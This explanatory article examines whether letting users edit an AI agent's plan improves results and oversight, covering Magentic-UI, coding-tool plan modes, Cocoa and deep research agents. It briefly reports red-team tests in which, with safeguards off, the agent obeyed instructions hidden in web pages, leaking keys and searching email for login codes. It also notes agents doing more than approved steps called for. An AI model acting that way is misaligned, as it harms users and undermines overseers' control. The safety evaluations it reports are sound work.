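# Editable plans before execution: whether revising an AI agent's plan improves results and oversight

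## What an editable plan is and what it is for

An editable plan is a written list of the steps an AI agent intends to take, which the user can read and change before the agent starts work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a search engine. It usually runs on a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots. Because an agent can spend money, send messages and alter files, its mistakes are often harder to undo than a wrong answer in a chat. Several coding and research assistants now show the user a plan first. This is expected to improve the finished work, because the user catches mistakes early, and to give the user more control over what the agent does. These two claims need separate evidence.

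### From a request to a booked flight

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which people worked with an agent on everyday tasks in a simulated environment. In one task, the user has an important meeting next Wednesday and asks for a morning flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow and a return flight tomorrow night.

The dates conflict if the meeting is in Amsterdam, which the request doesn't specify, and tomorrow is not that Wednesday, because the traveller would be home before the meeting. The experimenters still classed the agent's plan for this task as correct, and it presumably did follow the request.

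Plans in the experiment had numbered main steps, with sub-steps for the details, and the agent turned each main step into exactly one operation. The flight example below follows that format, with wording and an edit invented for illustration.

| Plan as proposed | Plan after the user's edit | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the outbound flight. 1.1 London to Amsterdam. 1.2 Tomorrow morning. | 1.2 Next Wednesday morning. | Book London to Amsterdam, next Wednesday, morning |
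| 2. Book the return flight. 2.1 Amsterdam to London. 2.2 Tomorrow night. | 2.2 Next Wednesday night. | Book Amsterdam to London, next Wednesday, night |

The left-hand column is the plan. Reading and judging it is plan review, whether or not the user changes anything. Changing the dates is a plan edit, which the user can make by typing into the plan or by telling the agent what to change. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes edits to the whole plan from edits to a selected part, and small operations, such as deleting a step, from compound ones, such as merging several steps. In the paper's prototype, the software applies a manual edit exactly as the user made it, but sends written feedback to a language model, which redrafts the plan or the selected part. A user who gives feedback therefore also has to check that the redraft contains the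 requested change and no others.

Plan approval is the acceptance that lets execution begin. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft in which the user has to press a button or type "accept" before the agent does anything.

After that, the executor, which is the model or component that turns the plan's steps into actions, takes over. An action is a single operation such as a click, a search, a payment or a change to a file. Executors have more latitude than the word suggests. The one in *RunAgent* (2026) works out conditions that a correct execution of the plan must meet. For each step, it then chooses whether to use a language model, newly written Python code or a ready-made tool. If a step keeps failing, it substitutes an answer from a language model so that the plan can finish. A user who approved the plan may have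 had no opinion on any of these choices, though RunAgent does let the user choose the method for a step in advance.

Action approval is permission for a single action, given just before the agent takes it. For some participants in the flight experiment, the agent displayed the operation it was about to perform, with the details filled in, and they could let it proceed, send feedback and get a new proposal, or pick a different operation by hand. Plan approval instead covers the whole course of work in advance, in general terms. A system can have both. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot in the plan. Much later, when the agent reaches the payment, she approves that separately.

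### Other texts that resemble a plan

Only some of the text that agents show their users is a plan in the sense used here. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, a tutorial for a coding tool, describes a typical sequence in which the agent writes an implementation plan and a task list before coding, shows the changed code as it works, and afterwards writes a walkthrough explaining what it did. The walkthrough is a report rather than a plan, because users can check it, object to it and ask for more work only after the agent has acted.

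A progress list is harder to distinguish from an editable plan, because it may be the same list with ticks added. Magentic-UI, for example, shows a progress bar over the steps that the user accepted. Once the agent has started work, the user can no longer choose how it begins, but can use the list to decide whether to interrupt.

A reasoning trace, which a model generates while it works out what to do, is the text most easily mistaken for a plan because it can appear before any action and mention steps. Unlike a plan, it also contains options that the model considers and drops, and the user neither edits nor accepts it. If the user changes a line in a plan before work begins, the system is designed to treat the new line as an instruction, which distinguishes a plan from a trace.

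### Planning with software before language models

By the mid-1990s, researchers were building systems in which people and software drafted plans together, an approach called mixed-initiative planning. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) defined it as a dialogue in which person and computer are roughly equal participants and each does what it does best. Tate's *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2* likewise described user and system narrowing down a set of partial plans with neither in charge. In TRAINS-95, a manager routed trains between cities by speech, typing and mouse. The software proposed a route as soon as it could find one, and the manager then criticised, corrected or accepted it. Ferguson and colleagues deliberately weakened the route-finder so that people would have to step in. It could plan only short stretches and picked among paths at random. More than 100 people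 used the system, which suggests that newcomers could plan this way but doesn't show that it improved their routes. Ferguson and colleagues also analysed an hour of conversation between pairs of people solving such problems. Evaluating or comparing options made up 25% of the utterances, slightly more than the 23% that suggested what to do. *A Cognitive Model for Collaborative Agents* (Ferguson and Allen, 2011) distinguishes an agent's private plan from a shared one, which exists only once the other party accepts a proposal, as when a user approves a plan from one of today's agents.

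Researchers in a parallel line of work graded how much a machine does on its own. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank, who studied remotely operated underwater robots, published a list of ten levels, from a human doing everything to a machine performing the entire task without help. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions of a system to automate and how far, and pointed out that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. With editable plans, for example, someone who no longer searches for flights reads plans about flights instead. A single scale also fits these agents poorly, since planning and execution can be automated to different degrees. The flight experiment tested all four combinations, with users taking part in planning, execution, both or neither.

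### Two aims that can come apart

Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that planning with the user has four benefits, three of which concern the result. First, a plan can reveal a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix, which matters when a run takes minutes to hours. Second, the user may know something that the agent does not. An agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. Third, the user may be the better planner in some fields.

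The remaining benefit is oversight, meaning that a person knows what the agent will do and can limit it. The user can get this benefit without editing the plan. A traveller who accepts a sound plan as written knows which bookings to expect, and had the chance to remove the return flight or add a price ceiling. Mozannar and colleagues describe the benefit of a transparent plan as letting the user monitor the agent less closely while it runs. This is safe only to the extent that the agent keeps to the plan. If it strays, having reviewed the plan is a weaker check than close monitoring would have been.

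Planning software for NASA's Mars rovers served the first aim but failed the second. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the program that helped ground staff plan each day's activities for the two rovers that landed in 2004. A staff member had to defend every plan before scientists and mission specialists at an approval meeting. MAPGEN's "plan all" command filled the day automatically and fitted in close to the maximum possible number of scientific observations. But the resulting plans had no intuitive structure, so the person presenting them had trouble explaining them. Staff rarely used the command. They preferred to insert a few observations at a time, which led to a similar plan but let them follow and adjust it along the way. The automatic plans also fell short on some measures of quality, because they ignored preferences that nobody had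 encoded, and the evidence is the builders' own account, not a controlled comparison. Still, presenters had trouble at the meeting because the plans were hard to understand, and adding more observations per day would not have fixed that.

The flight example can also fail in the opposite way. The traveller might read every line of the plan, move both flights to the wrong week by mistake, and have the agent book exactly that. The traveller knew and determined what the agent would do, but the tickets are useless. Alternatively, the agent might show no plan and only ask which day the meeting is. The answer would fix the booking, but the traveller still wouldn't know which airline account or payment card the agent was about to use.

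In introducing the flight experiment, He and colleagues cite earlier findings that people become more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can modify its output. An edit button may therefore increase people's use of an agent, or their feeling of control over it, without changing the results or their actual control.

### What has to hold for an edit to help

For an edit to improve the result, the plan must contain something worth changing, the user must see it, the edit must be right, and the agent must follow it. Each condition matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the chance that a plan edit helps is a product:

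P(edit helps) = P(fault in the plan) × P(user sees it, given the fault) × P(edit is right, given both) × P(agent follows it, given all three)

With made-up values of 0.8 for every factor, the product is about 0.41, so a process that looks dependable at each stage would help in fewer than half of all cases.

The scale He and colleagues used to grade plans in the flight experiment is a usable list of faults worth changing. A plan may leave out part of the request, combine two operations in one step, call for the wrong operation, or get a detail wrong or omit it. An editor has little to gain from changing a plan with none of these faults. Some problems never appear in a plan, such as a flight that sells out between approval and booking.

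Whether a user notices a fault depends on what they compare the plan with. The flight plan matches the request line by line, so the user will find the mistake only by checking the plan against their own calendar. Users can notice other faults only if they know how the agent carries out a plan. A step that read "book both flights" would look complete to most people, but each step allows only one operation, so the agent could miss one of the bookings. The experimenters had to teach participants this rule and gave them a button for splitting steps.

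A user who finds a real fault in a plan can still choose the wrong fix, or word the request so that the agent does. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, Allen and Ferguson showed how such requests can be ambiguous, using a prototype that planned the evacuation of a fictitious island. If the user says "Use a helicopter instead," changing only the vehicle could make the plan incoherent, because a helicopter may carry far fewer people than a truck. The system has to judge whether to alter that step or return to the goal and replan. Allen and Ferguson also held that a plan should change as little as possible when the user adds a constraint, because a planner that computes a new best plan after every remark confuses and frustrates people.

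Plan adherence is whether the agent then follows the edited plan. Mozannar and colleagues note that an agent may deviate from what the user agreed to, so they let the user watch the work and interrupt it. But an agent that follows edits faithfully will also follow bad ones. The product above counts only the successes. A full account would subtract the damage from wrong edits that the agent carried out and the time users spend reading plans that needed no change.

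Oversight depends on somewhat different conditions. The plan must mention the actions the user would care about, the user must understand what it says about them, and the agent must carry out the plan and do nothing else of consequence. The plan doesn't need to contain a fault, since knowing about a sound plan is also useful.

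## How agents propose a plan, take edits and start work

Microsoft's prototype Magentic-UI first checks whether a request is clear, then proposes a plan for the user to edit and accept. Current coding tools follow roughly the same order, but they differ in what they block during planning and in what the agent may do once the user accepts. Magentic-UI is the best place to start because Mozannar and colleagues described in detail how it works and tested it, although their tests show little about the effect of plan edits alone.

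### From a request to an accepted plan

In Magentic-UI, a language model called the Orchestrator talks to the user, writes the plan and assigns each step to another agent, such as WebSurfer, which operates a browser, or Coder, which writes and runs programs. The Orchestrator first judges whether it needs more information and, if so, asks the user a question. If it fails to detect that information is missing, the user's first chance to notice is when the plan appears. When Mozannar and colleagues tried the system with 12 people, five wanted more clarifying questions about underspecified tasks. One wanted it to ask about budget and diet when recommending restaurants.

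The Orchestrator then writes the plan, and may search the web or look up plans from the user's earlier tasks while doing so. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. For example, a plan to put the latest arXiv papers on computer use into a CSV spreadsheet has two steps. WebSurfer searches for the papers and collects their details, then Coder writes a file with each paper's title, authors, date, abstract and link. The user might add a date range to the first step or drop the abstracts from the second.

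The user can type these changes into the plan, describe them in a message, or ask for a new plan. The Orchestrator then writes an updated version for the user to review, and this repeats until the user accepts. Unlike in the prototype by He, Kim and colleagues, even a direct edit therefore seems to pass through a language model, so the user has some reason to reread the other steps before accepting.

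### Why an edit has to reach the agent's own plan

Editing the displayed plan changes what the agent does only if the edit reaches the plan the agent follows. Suppose that plan is a Python program that collects ten papers, and the interface shows the user a summary in English. Changing "ten" to "twenty" in the summary has no effect unless some component also changes the number in the program. That is easy enough for a number, but an instruction such as "skip anything too technical" may have no counterpart in the program.

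Mozannar and colleagues largely avoid this problem by having the user and the agent share one plan, written as a list of instructions in ordinary language. They note that a Python program would allow much more complicated plans but would be harder for users to understand. Their list has no branches or parallel steps. A user can write "if this shop is closed, try another" inside a step, but the interface can't show the second shop as a separate path.

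The shared format also lets people keep their edits. The user can have Magentic-UI turn the record of a finished task, including their own messages, into a saved plan. They can edit that plan, run it again or attach it to a similar request. Someone who books the same shuttle every week would then need to correct the pick-up spot only once. The 12-person study didn't test this feature.

### From acceptance to the finished task

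Once the user accepts the plan, the Orchestrator keeps track of the current step. In each round, it fills in a short record of whether the plan still works, whether the step is complete, which agent should act next and what to tell that agent. It moves to the next step when the current one is complete, and gives a final answer after the last. The interface groups the agents' actions under the step they belong to and collapses them when the step ends. The user can pause the work at any point to change the upcoming steps or take over the browser.

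If the Orchestrator decides that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. In tests without a user, the agent replanned in 52.9% of tasks on WebGames, a set of browser puzzles. That rate is probably higher than in ordinary work, because each puzzle displays a password when solved and the agent keeps trying until it gets one. Still, replanning that often would require many approvals, and three of the 12 participants already found it excessive to have to approve a plan after requesting a change to it.

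Users never see a new plan when an agent makes smaller changes to its approach. An agent can perform several actions within one step and recover from errors without consulting the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more in a step than the step's description called for.

Asking for approval again when the plan changes can also help protect against attacks. Mozannar and colleagues tested 24 attempts to misuse or trick the agent. In one, a fake browser update appeared mid-task, and the agent recognised it as phishing, made a new plan and waited for approval. None of the 24 attempts worked on the default system, but that system also had action approval, isolated software containers and a browser without the user's logins. When the researchers switched safeguards off, the agent followed instructions hidden in web pages, leaking private keys and searching email for login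 codes. The safeguards clearly mattered as a group, but how much plan approval contributed is unknown.

### What the tests of Magentic-UI measured

Mozannar and colleagues first ran the system without a user, in April and May 2025, on two OpenAI models that newer ones have long overtaken. It solved 42.5% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks, and 27.6% of those in AssistantBench, which requires long web searches. It completed 82.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, which uses live websites, and 45.5% of those in WebGames. People score 92% on GAIA and 95.7% on WebGames, so a helpful user had plenty of room to improve the results.

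In these runs the system accepted its own plans, so the scores measure the agent's own performance, not the effect of a user steering it. On GAIA, AssistantBench and WebVoyager, the median plan a user would have had to read had two steps, and the longest had nine. A two-step plan is quick to review but leaves many decisions to the agent.

The second test, on 162 GAIA tasks, added a simulated user, a language model that played the part of a person. The agent solved 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model than the agent, and 51.9% with one that ran on the same model as the agent but had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. These gains are large, but they are not necessarily evidence for plan editing.

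But the simulated user gave feedback on the plan, answered when the agent got stuck during execution, and supplied an answer itself whenever the agent failed to produce one. Mozannar and colleagues didn't test plan feedback alone. The gain with the user who had extra information was 21.6 percentage points. That user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and the agent asked it for help in 10%. If all of those interventions turned failures into successes, they could account for the entire gain without any benefit from plan feedback.

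That extreme case is more plausible than it sounds, because the extra information often contained the correct answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal it, and report that it did so in 6% of tasks where the agent reached its own final answer. When the agent didn't reach one, a simulated user that had the solution may well have answered correctly.

The stronger model without notes is a somewhat better test because the agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks. Help during execution can therefore explain at most about 4 of the 12 points gained. The rest came from plan feedback, substitute answers or chance, in unknown proportions.

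Mozannar and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real person can step in at any time. This seems too confident, because real users rarely have a worked solution and may skim a plan that a language model would read in full.

In the third test, the hour-long study, 12 people had three tasks running at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Seven participants edited plans to include their own preferences. Four found the agent followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it didn't incorporate their changes. Ten also changed the plan during the work, which suggests that people don't think of everything beforehand, but these changes had mixed success. One participant admitted to being lenient with plans because they didn't know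 exactly what the system could do.

Participants gave the system a usability score of 74.58 out of 100. While 75% agreed it was easy to use, only 41.7% said they would like to use it frequently. Nobody did the same tasks without an editable plan, so the study can't show whether the edits improved the pizza order or the recipe list. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure productivity and that doing so would take long-term controlled trials.

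### Plan modes in coding tools

Most people are likely to encounter editable plans in coding agents. Developers want them partly because agents tend to start work immediately. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that the agent at Zup, a software company, began editing files and running commands as soon as it received a request. The team added a planning mode in which the user could review, modify or reject the plan before the agent started work.

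The makers of the main commercial tools document similar modes. The comparison below draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Cursor's *Plan Mode*, and two Microsoft pages, *Plan work with agents in VS Code* and *Plan Before You Build* (2026), the second of which covers Microsoft's other code editor. The location of Claude Code's plan file comes from a third-party reference, *File & Directory Handling*, because Anthropic's page on plan mode doesn't give it.

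| Tool | Limits during planning | Where the plan is kept | Editing in place | What acceptance permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No edits to source files, with one exception; some commands can run | The user's home directory, by default | Yes, in a text editor | File edits, which the user approves one by one or leaves to automatic checks |
| Cursor | No code before the user starts the build; no list of blocked tools | The user's home directory, with an option to save it in the project | Yes, as a file or through chat | Building the plan |
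| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Implementation waits for approval; no list of blocked tools | A plan file belonging to the session | Yes, with comments on individual passages | Implementation under the session's permissions, or approval alone |
| GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio | Read-only exploration and no code changes | A file in a `.copilot/plans` folder | Yes, as a file or through chat | Creating and editing files step by step |

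All four let the user edit the plan, so the bigger differences are in what limits apply during planning and after acceptance. Microsoft points out that telling the agent in plain words to propose a plan and wait guides its behaviour without changing its permissions. A plan mode should limit what the agent can do while it plans. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the planning component never receives tools for changing files, so it can't try to use them. An earlier design switched the whole agent into a read-only state, but the agent sometimes failed to leave it and a person had to step in.

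Claude Code is less strict. During planning, the agent can explore a project by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. Where Claude Code's automatic mode is available, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews these commands by default. Otherwise the user has to approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. The exception in the table concerns terminal sessions in which the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. In those sessions, Anthropic doesn't guarantee in its documentation that edits stay blocked, and planning commands run without classifier review or an approval prompt, so plan mode gives the user less protection than its name suggests.

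Accepting a plan can also permit more than the plan describes. The options on Claude Code's approval screen include approving the plan and reviewing every edit, or approving it and switching to automatic mode, where the classifier checks actions instead of the user. Anthropic warns that automatic mode doesn't guarantee safety. Two developers can therefore accept the same plan but agree to very different amounts of unsupervised work. Users could also approve a plan by mistake, because Shift+Tab normally switches between modes but approves the plan on the approval screen.

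Microsoft states that approving a plan in Copilot for VS Code is a separate decision from approving the agent's actions. The user can approve a plan without starting it, start it under the session's existing permissions, or let the agent continue on its own. The interface disables approval while the user has unsubmitted comments, so they can't accidentally approve a plan they meant to change. In xAI's coding tool, plan review stays in place even if the user has chosen to approve all actions automatically.

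In an older version of Copilot's planning feature, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, a user's edits may not reach the agent. The "Open in Editor" button makes a copy of the plan, so if the user revises the copy and then starts the implementation from the chat, the agent might work from the original. The current version opens the actual plan file.

If the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor's documentation advises users to undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again. Cursor says this is often faster than correcting the work through further messages. This approach makes sense for code, where an editor can restore earlier files, but a user can't undo a sent email in the same way.

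Other developers have built better plan editors on top of existing agents. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser interface for agents that normally run in a text-only terminal. It shows each step of a plan as a card labelled by type, such as running code or changing files, and users can rewrite, reorder or remove cards. In the paper's one planning example, Claude Code had to plan the training of an image-recognition model. In the terminal, it asked the user to choose a software framework before showing any later steps. In AgentClick, the user saw the whole plan and added requirements to save the model every ten rounds of training and keep the graphics processor more than 90% busy. The agent included both.

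Zhuang and colleagues describe the example as an illustration, not a controlled study. It also favours their interface, because it compares a complete plan with a single question. A fairer comparison would be with Claude Code's own plan mode, which can open the complete plan in a text editor. The cards may well be easier to scan and rearrange than a text file, but Zhuang and colleagues did not measure this.

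### How developers use plans at work

HULA, a 2024 system from the software company Atlassian, was an early use of plan approval. An AI agent drafted a coding plan, which engineers could edit and approve before the agent wrote any code. According to *AppLooper* (2026), which summarises the work by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, engineers felt that HULA could reduce the effort of planning and coding for some straightforward tasks, but they still had concerns about code quality. These perceptions are of the whole system, which also wrote code and took feedback on it, so they don't isolate the benefit of changing the plan. Coding agents have also improved greatly since 2024.

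*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities. Planning came last, with only 34% giving agents high autonomy, compared with 53% for testing. Developers therefore seem to want a say in the plan, although 13% let the agent plan independently. The type of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, whereas differences between developers explained 27.6%, so a tool that forces every user through the same plan review would suit some of them badly.

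Developers in the survey most often said they interrupted an agent because it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they requested (51%). A plan could plausibly have revealed the first two problems before work began. The third is harder to catch this way because an agent can still go beyond an agreed plan. Among developers who had interrupted an agent for changing too much, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

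Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers and rejected well over half of the submissions as incomplete, careless or otherwise unusable, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. They also asked volunteers about their habits and preferences, and people don't always accurately report how carefully they supervise software.

Records of real sessions avoid that problem. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses developers' conversations with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts. Much of the correction seems to happen after the agent has responded. This would support planning first if users were mostly objecting to finished code. But the totals don't separate those objections from objections to a proposed plan, which plan review is meant to invite.

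A third kind of evidence comes from plan files that developers store alongside their code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) finds that few open-source projects publish such files, though developers probably keep many more on their own machines. It describes the files' effect on outcomes as the most pressing open question and proposes a comparison within one Salesforce project. Researchers would check whether changes with a plan file are accepted faster and undone less often than changes of similar size by the same people without one. This would be worth doing, but developers choose which tasks to plan and presumably plan the difficult ones, which could bias the comparison. It would also measure the effect of having a plan, which may differ from the effect of editing it.

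There seem to be no public figures on how often Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot users turn on plan mode, change a plan or accept it untouched. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether people check plans carefully or approve them as a formality. Cursor claims that most new features at the company begin with an agent writing a plan and that this significantly improves the code, but it gives no measurements. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers don't simply trust an agent and accept what it produces. This finding is equally consistent with careful review of the plan and careful review of the code afterwards.

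Opinions also vary on whether the extra step is still necessary. In the comments on Microsoft's May 2026 announcement of the Visual Studio feature, one developer said planning had narrowed the gap between what he meant and how the agent interpreted it. Another joked that the feature had arrived just as most people realised they no longer needed it. Better agents may make fewer planning mistakes, but they have no access to preferences the user never stated.

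### Agents without a plan to edit

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied people using Operator and Manus, two agents that had no step for editing and accepting a plan. Operator was OpenAI's browser agent and has since become part of ChatGPT. Manus is a general-purpose agent that typically outlines its steps and then shows a detailed log of its actions. Users could send messages to either agent or take over the computer while it worked. The 31 participants used chatbots regularly but had never used agents of this kind. Each had two 20-minute sessions, with tasks such as planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk or deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

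Most participants managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and were generally impressed. But the agents' abilities didn't match what people expected, and the agents acted as if people already trusted them, though they hadn't earned that trust. They also didn't adapt to different ways of working together, overwhelmed people with communication, and lacked the awareness of their own limits and progress that good collaboration requires.

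An editable plan might help with the first of these problems, because a user who sees "compare flights on two websites" learns what the agent is about to try. It might also suit people who want to settle the details of a holiday before the search begins, while others could accept the plan and leave the rest to the agent. It would do little to show that the agent deserves trust, since an unreliable agent can write a sensible plan. It could also make the communication problem worse, because it gives users one more text to read.

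These are guesses about a remedy that Shome and colleagues didn't test. Both agents lacked an editable plan, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that this lack caused any of the difficulties. But Manus did outline its steps and difficulties still occurred, so an outline alone isn't enough to prevent them.

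## Editable plans in research assistants

Plan editing should be especially useful when an agent does research. Google, OpenAI and other companies offer "deep research" agents, which spend several minutes or longer finding and reading sources, then write a report with citations. If the agent misunderstands the question at the start, the user may not find out until the report arrives. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDRBench* that such errors can carry over into the search and then into the report.

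Research questions also tend to leave a lot open. Someone who asks for a report on heat pumps may want to know the running costs for an old house, or which manufacturers to invest in. The two reports would need different sources, and a few corrections wouldn't turn one into the other. If the plan's first step is to compare manufacturers' profits, a homeowner who wanted running costs can spot the misunderstanding in seconds, without knowing how the agent works.

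*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot survey in which users of these agents were willing to do more work up front to avoid a poor report, because each report takes minutes to write.

### A literature task in Cocoa

Cocoa is a document editor with a built-in agent for scientific researchers. Users can edit the agent's plan, do some of the steps themselves and keep changing the plan as results arrive. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) took the idea from computational notebooks, in which programmers run code one block at a time and see each result below it. In Cocoa, the blocks are plan steps written in ordinary language.

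In the paper, a fictional researcher named Nora has a question in her project notes about new ways for AI agents to get feedback from people. She highlights the question, and the agent reads the rest of her notes and offers several plans. She picks a plan to list relevant topics, search for papers, and look for connections between them.

Before the agent starts, Nora decides which steps she and the agent will each do. She leaves the broad search to the agent because it is laborious and a mistake would do little harm. She will choose a few papers for the search to start from and draw the connections herself. She also rewrites one step so that it looks for prominent authors first, deletes a summary she doesn't need and adds a step at the end.

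Nora's rewrite can affect the rest of the plan. For example, a step that searches outwards from a set of papers no longer makes sense if the previous step now produces a list of authors. Cocoa detects such conflicts and replaces the later steps with new ones. She then has to review the new steps too.

She can run the whole plan at once or go step by step. After the agent has listed topics, Cocoa pauses at the step she kept, and she adds some papers that a collaborator recommended. The agent's search results appear in a side panel, and she removes a few that are old or come from less relevant venues. One author in the results interests her, so she changes the next step to look up that author's papers and runs it again. The agent then reruns the rest of the plan with the new material. She finds its summary of common themes shallow, so she takes over that step, reads the papers herself and deletes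 the following step because it is repetitive.

Some of these changes edit a step's output rather than the plan, as when Nora removes papers from the search results. Cocoa supports both kinds of change, which makes it harder to tell which is responsible for any benefit.

### Cocoa's three studies

Feng, Pu and colleagues first held hour-long sessions with nine PhD students, who brought documents from their own projects. The students also tried a mock assistant, for which a researcher typed their requests into Perplexity, an AI search engine, and pasted the answers into a document. All nine wanted AI help with the literature, but participants preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said tinkering with the material was as helpful as the final result, and another worried about losing a sense of ownership. Cocoa lets users keep steps for themselves because of these preferences,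 though they come from a small group of people in computing.

Fourteen PhD students and two postdocs took part in the lab study between October and December 2024. Each spent 25 minutes using Cocoa on an open question from their own project, and 25 minutes on another using a chat window next to an ordinary document. The researchers assigned the questions at random and varied the order. Both versions used the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the same literature search tools.

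| Measure | Chat | Cocoa | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived: easy to steer (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | p = 0.005 |
| Perceived: easy to use (median, 1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4 | p = 1.000 |
| Perceived: general utility (median, 1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | p = 0.7 |
| Observed: share of session spent inspecting output | 54.1% | 33.6% | p < 0.001, d = 0.99 |
| Observed: share spent refining output or doing steps | 3.1% | 15.2% | p < 0.001, d = 1.07 |
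| Observed: share spent planning | 17.4% | 21.5% | p = 0.33, d = 0.25 |

The d values are calculated from the published test statistics and the number of participants. Each is the average difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference, so a value near 1 is large.

No participant rated the chat version as easier to steer than Cocoa. But participants spent only slightly more time planning in Cocoa, and that difference could easily be chance. The increase in time spent refining results was much larger. The study therefore provides at least as much evidence about letting people correct intermediate results as about letting them edit plans.

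Participants felt more in control with Cocoa than with the chat version, but didn't rate it as more useful. The utility score combined three questions about how useful and insightful they found the system. No independent expert graded the notes they wrote at the end, so it is unknown whether Cocoa led to better research. Feng, Pu and colleagues also conclude that Cocoa is no harder to use than chat, but a study of 16 people could miss a moderate difference. Participants had also watched a six-minute video about Cocoa and practised with it for about ten minutes, whereas the chat version came without a tutorial.

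System logs show that over 86 completed steps, participants edited step descriptions 28 times, changed who would do a step 15 times, added 12 steps and deleted four. Cocoa replaced later steps on its own 14 times. Feng, Pu and colleagues note that participants accepted most steps as written. Those steps may have been good, or people may not have thought hard about them. The totals don't separate edits made before the first step ran from edits made after seeing a result. The researchers had shortened the plans to about three steps to fit the session, and people might review plans of the usual five or six steps less carefully.

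In the third study, seven of the 16 participants used Cocoa on a real project for a week. The researchers asked them to spend at least 90 minutes with it in total, and interviewed them afterwards. The participants found Cocoa most helpful for searching the literature and for the early stages of a project. One estimated that summarising 20 papers would normally take a day but took around a minute in Cocoa.

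The seven participants also kept more steps for themselves during the week than in the lab, where most participants had handed everything to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do and one because time felt short. During the week, people reserved steps such as deep reading, running experiments and developing arguments. One often kept the last step because he didn't trust the agent with the project's main innovation. Feng, Pu and colleagues describe this change without giving totals. The seven had also volunteered from the first group, so they may have liked Cocoa more than the others did, and they had no other system to compare it with. Their choices still suggest that researchers who rely on a short lab session can underestimate how much of a plan people want to carry out themselves.

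### What commercial products let users change

OpenAI's deep research initially had no editable plan. OpenAI's early guide, *how educators are using deep research*, describes an agent that usually asks follow-up questions and then starts work, while a sidebar summarises the steps it has taken. OpenAI added plan editing on 10 February 2026, according to a copy of its announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026).

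OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes the current process. The user describes the result they need and can choose websites or files as sources. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, then proposes a plan that the user can review and modify before the research begins. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the user edits the plan directly or asks for changes in a message. TechFinitive's review, *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses*, adds that the user can cancel at this stage. During the research, the user can follow its progress and interrupt at any time to change its focus or the sources it may use.

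Users can control the sources without editing the plan. They can list websites and have the agent either search only those or favour them while searching the rest of the web. For someone mainly worried about unreliable sources, this may be more useful than rewriting the plan.

ChatGPT's deep research can read from connected apps such as Google Drive, but OpenAI states that it doesn't change anything in them. Approving a research plan is therefore less consequential than approving a plan to edit code. The most likely harm is a poor report, although users may still care which of their private files the agent reads.

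Google documents its plan editing for developers who build the research agent into their own software. In Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the relevant setting is called `collaborative_planning`. Without it, the agent starts its research as soon as it gets a request. With it, the process has up to three stages:

1. The developer's program sends the request with the setting turned on, and the agent returns a plan instead of a report.
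2. The user can ask for changes in a message. In Google's example, the user has requested research on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and now asks for less history and more comparison with competitors' hardware. The agent sends back a revised plan, and the user can repeat this stage.
3. The program turns the setting off or leaves it out, which counts as approval. The agent then does the research in the background and returns the report.

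The approval message in Google's example is "Plan looks good!", but the setting, not the message, starts the agent. A developer who forgot the setting when passing on a correction would presumably start the research before the user had seen the revised plan. Feng, Pu and colleagues describe Google's consumer version as similar, in that the user sends feedback and the agent generates the plan again. In both versions, as with any plan that a model redrafts, the user needs to reread the whole plan after each request.

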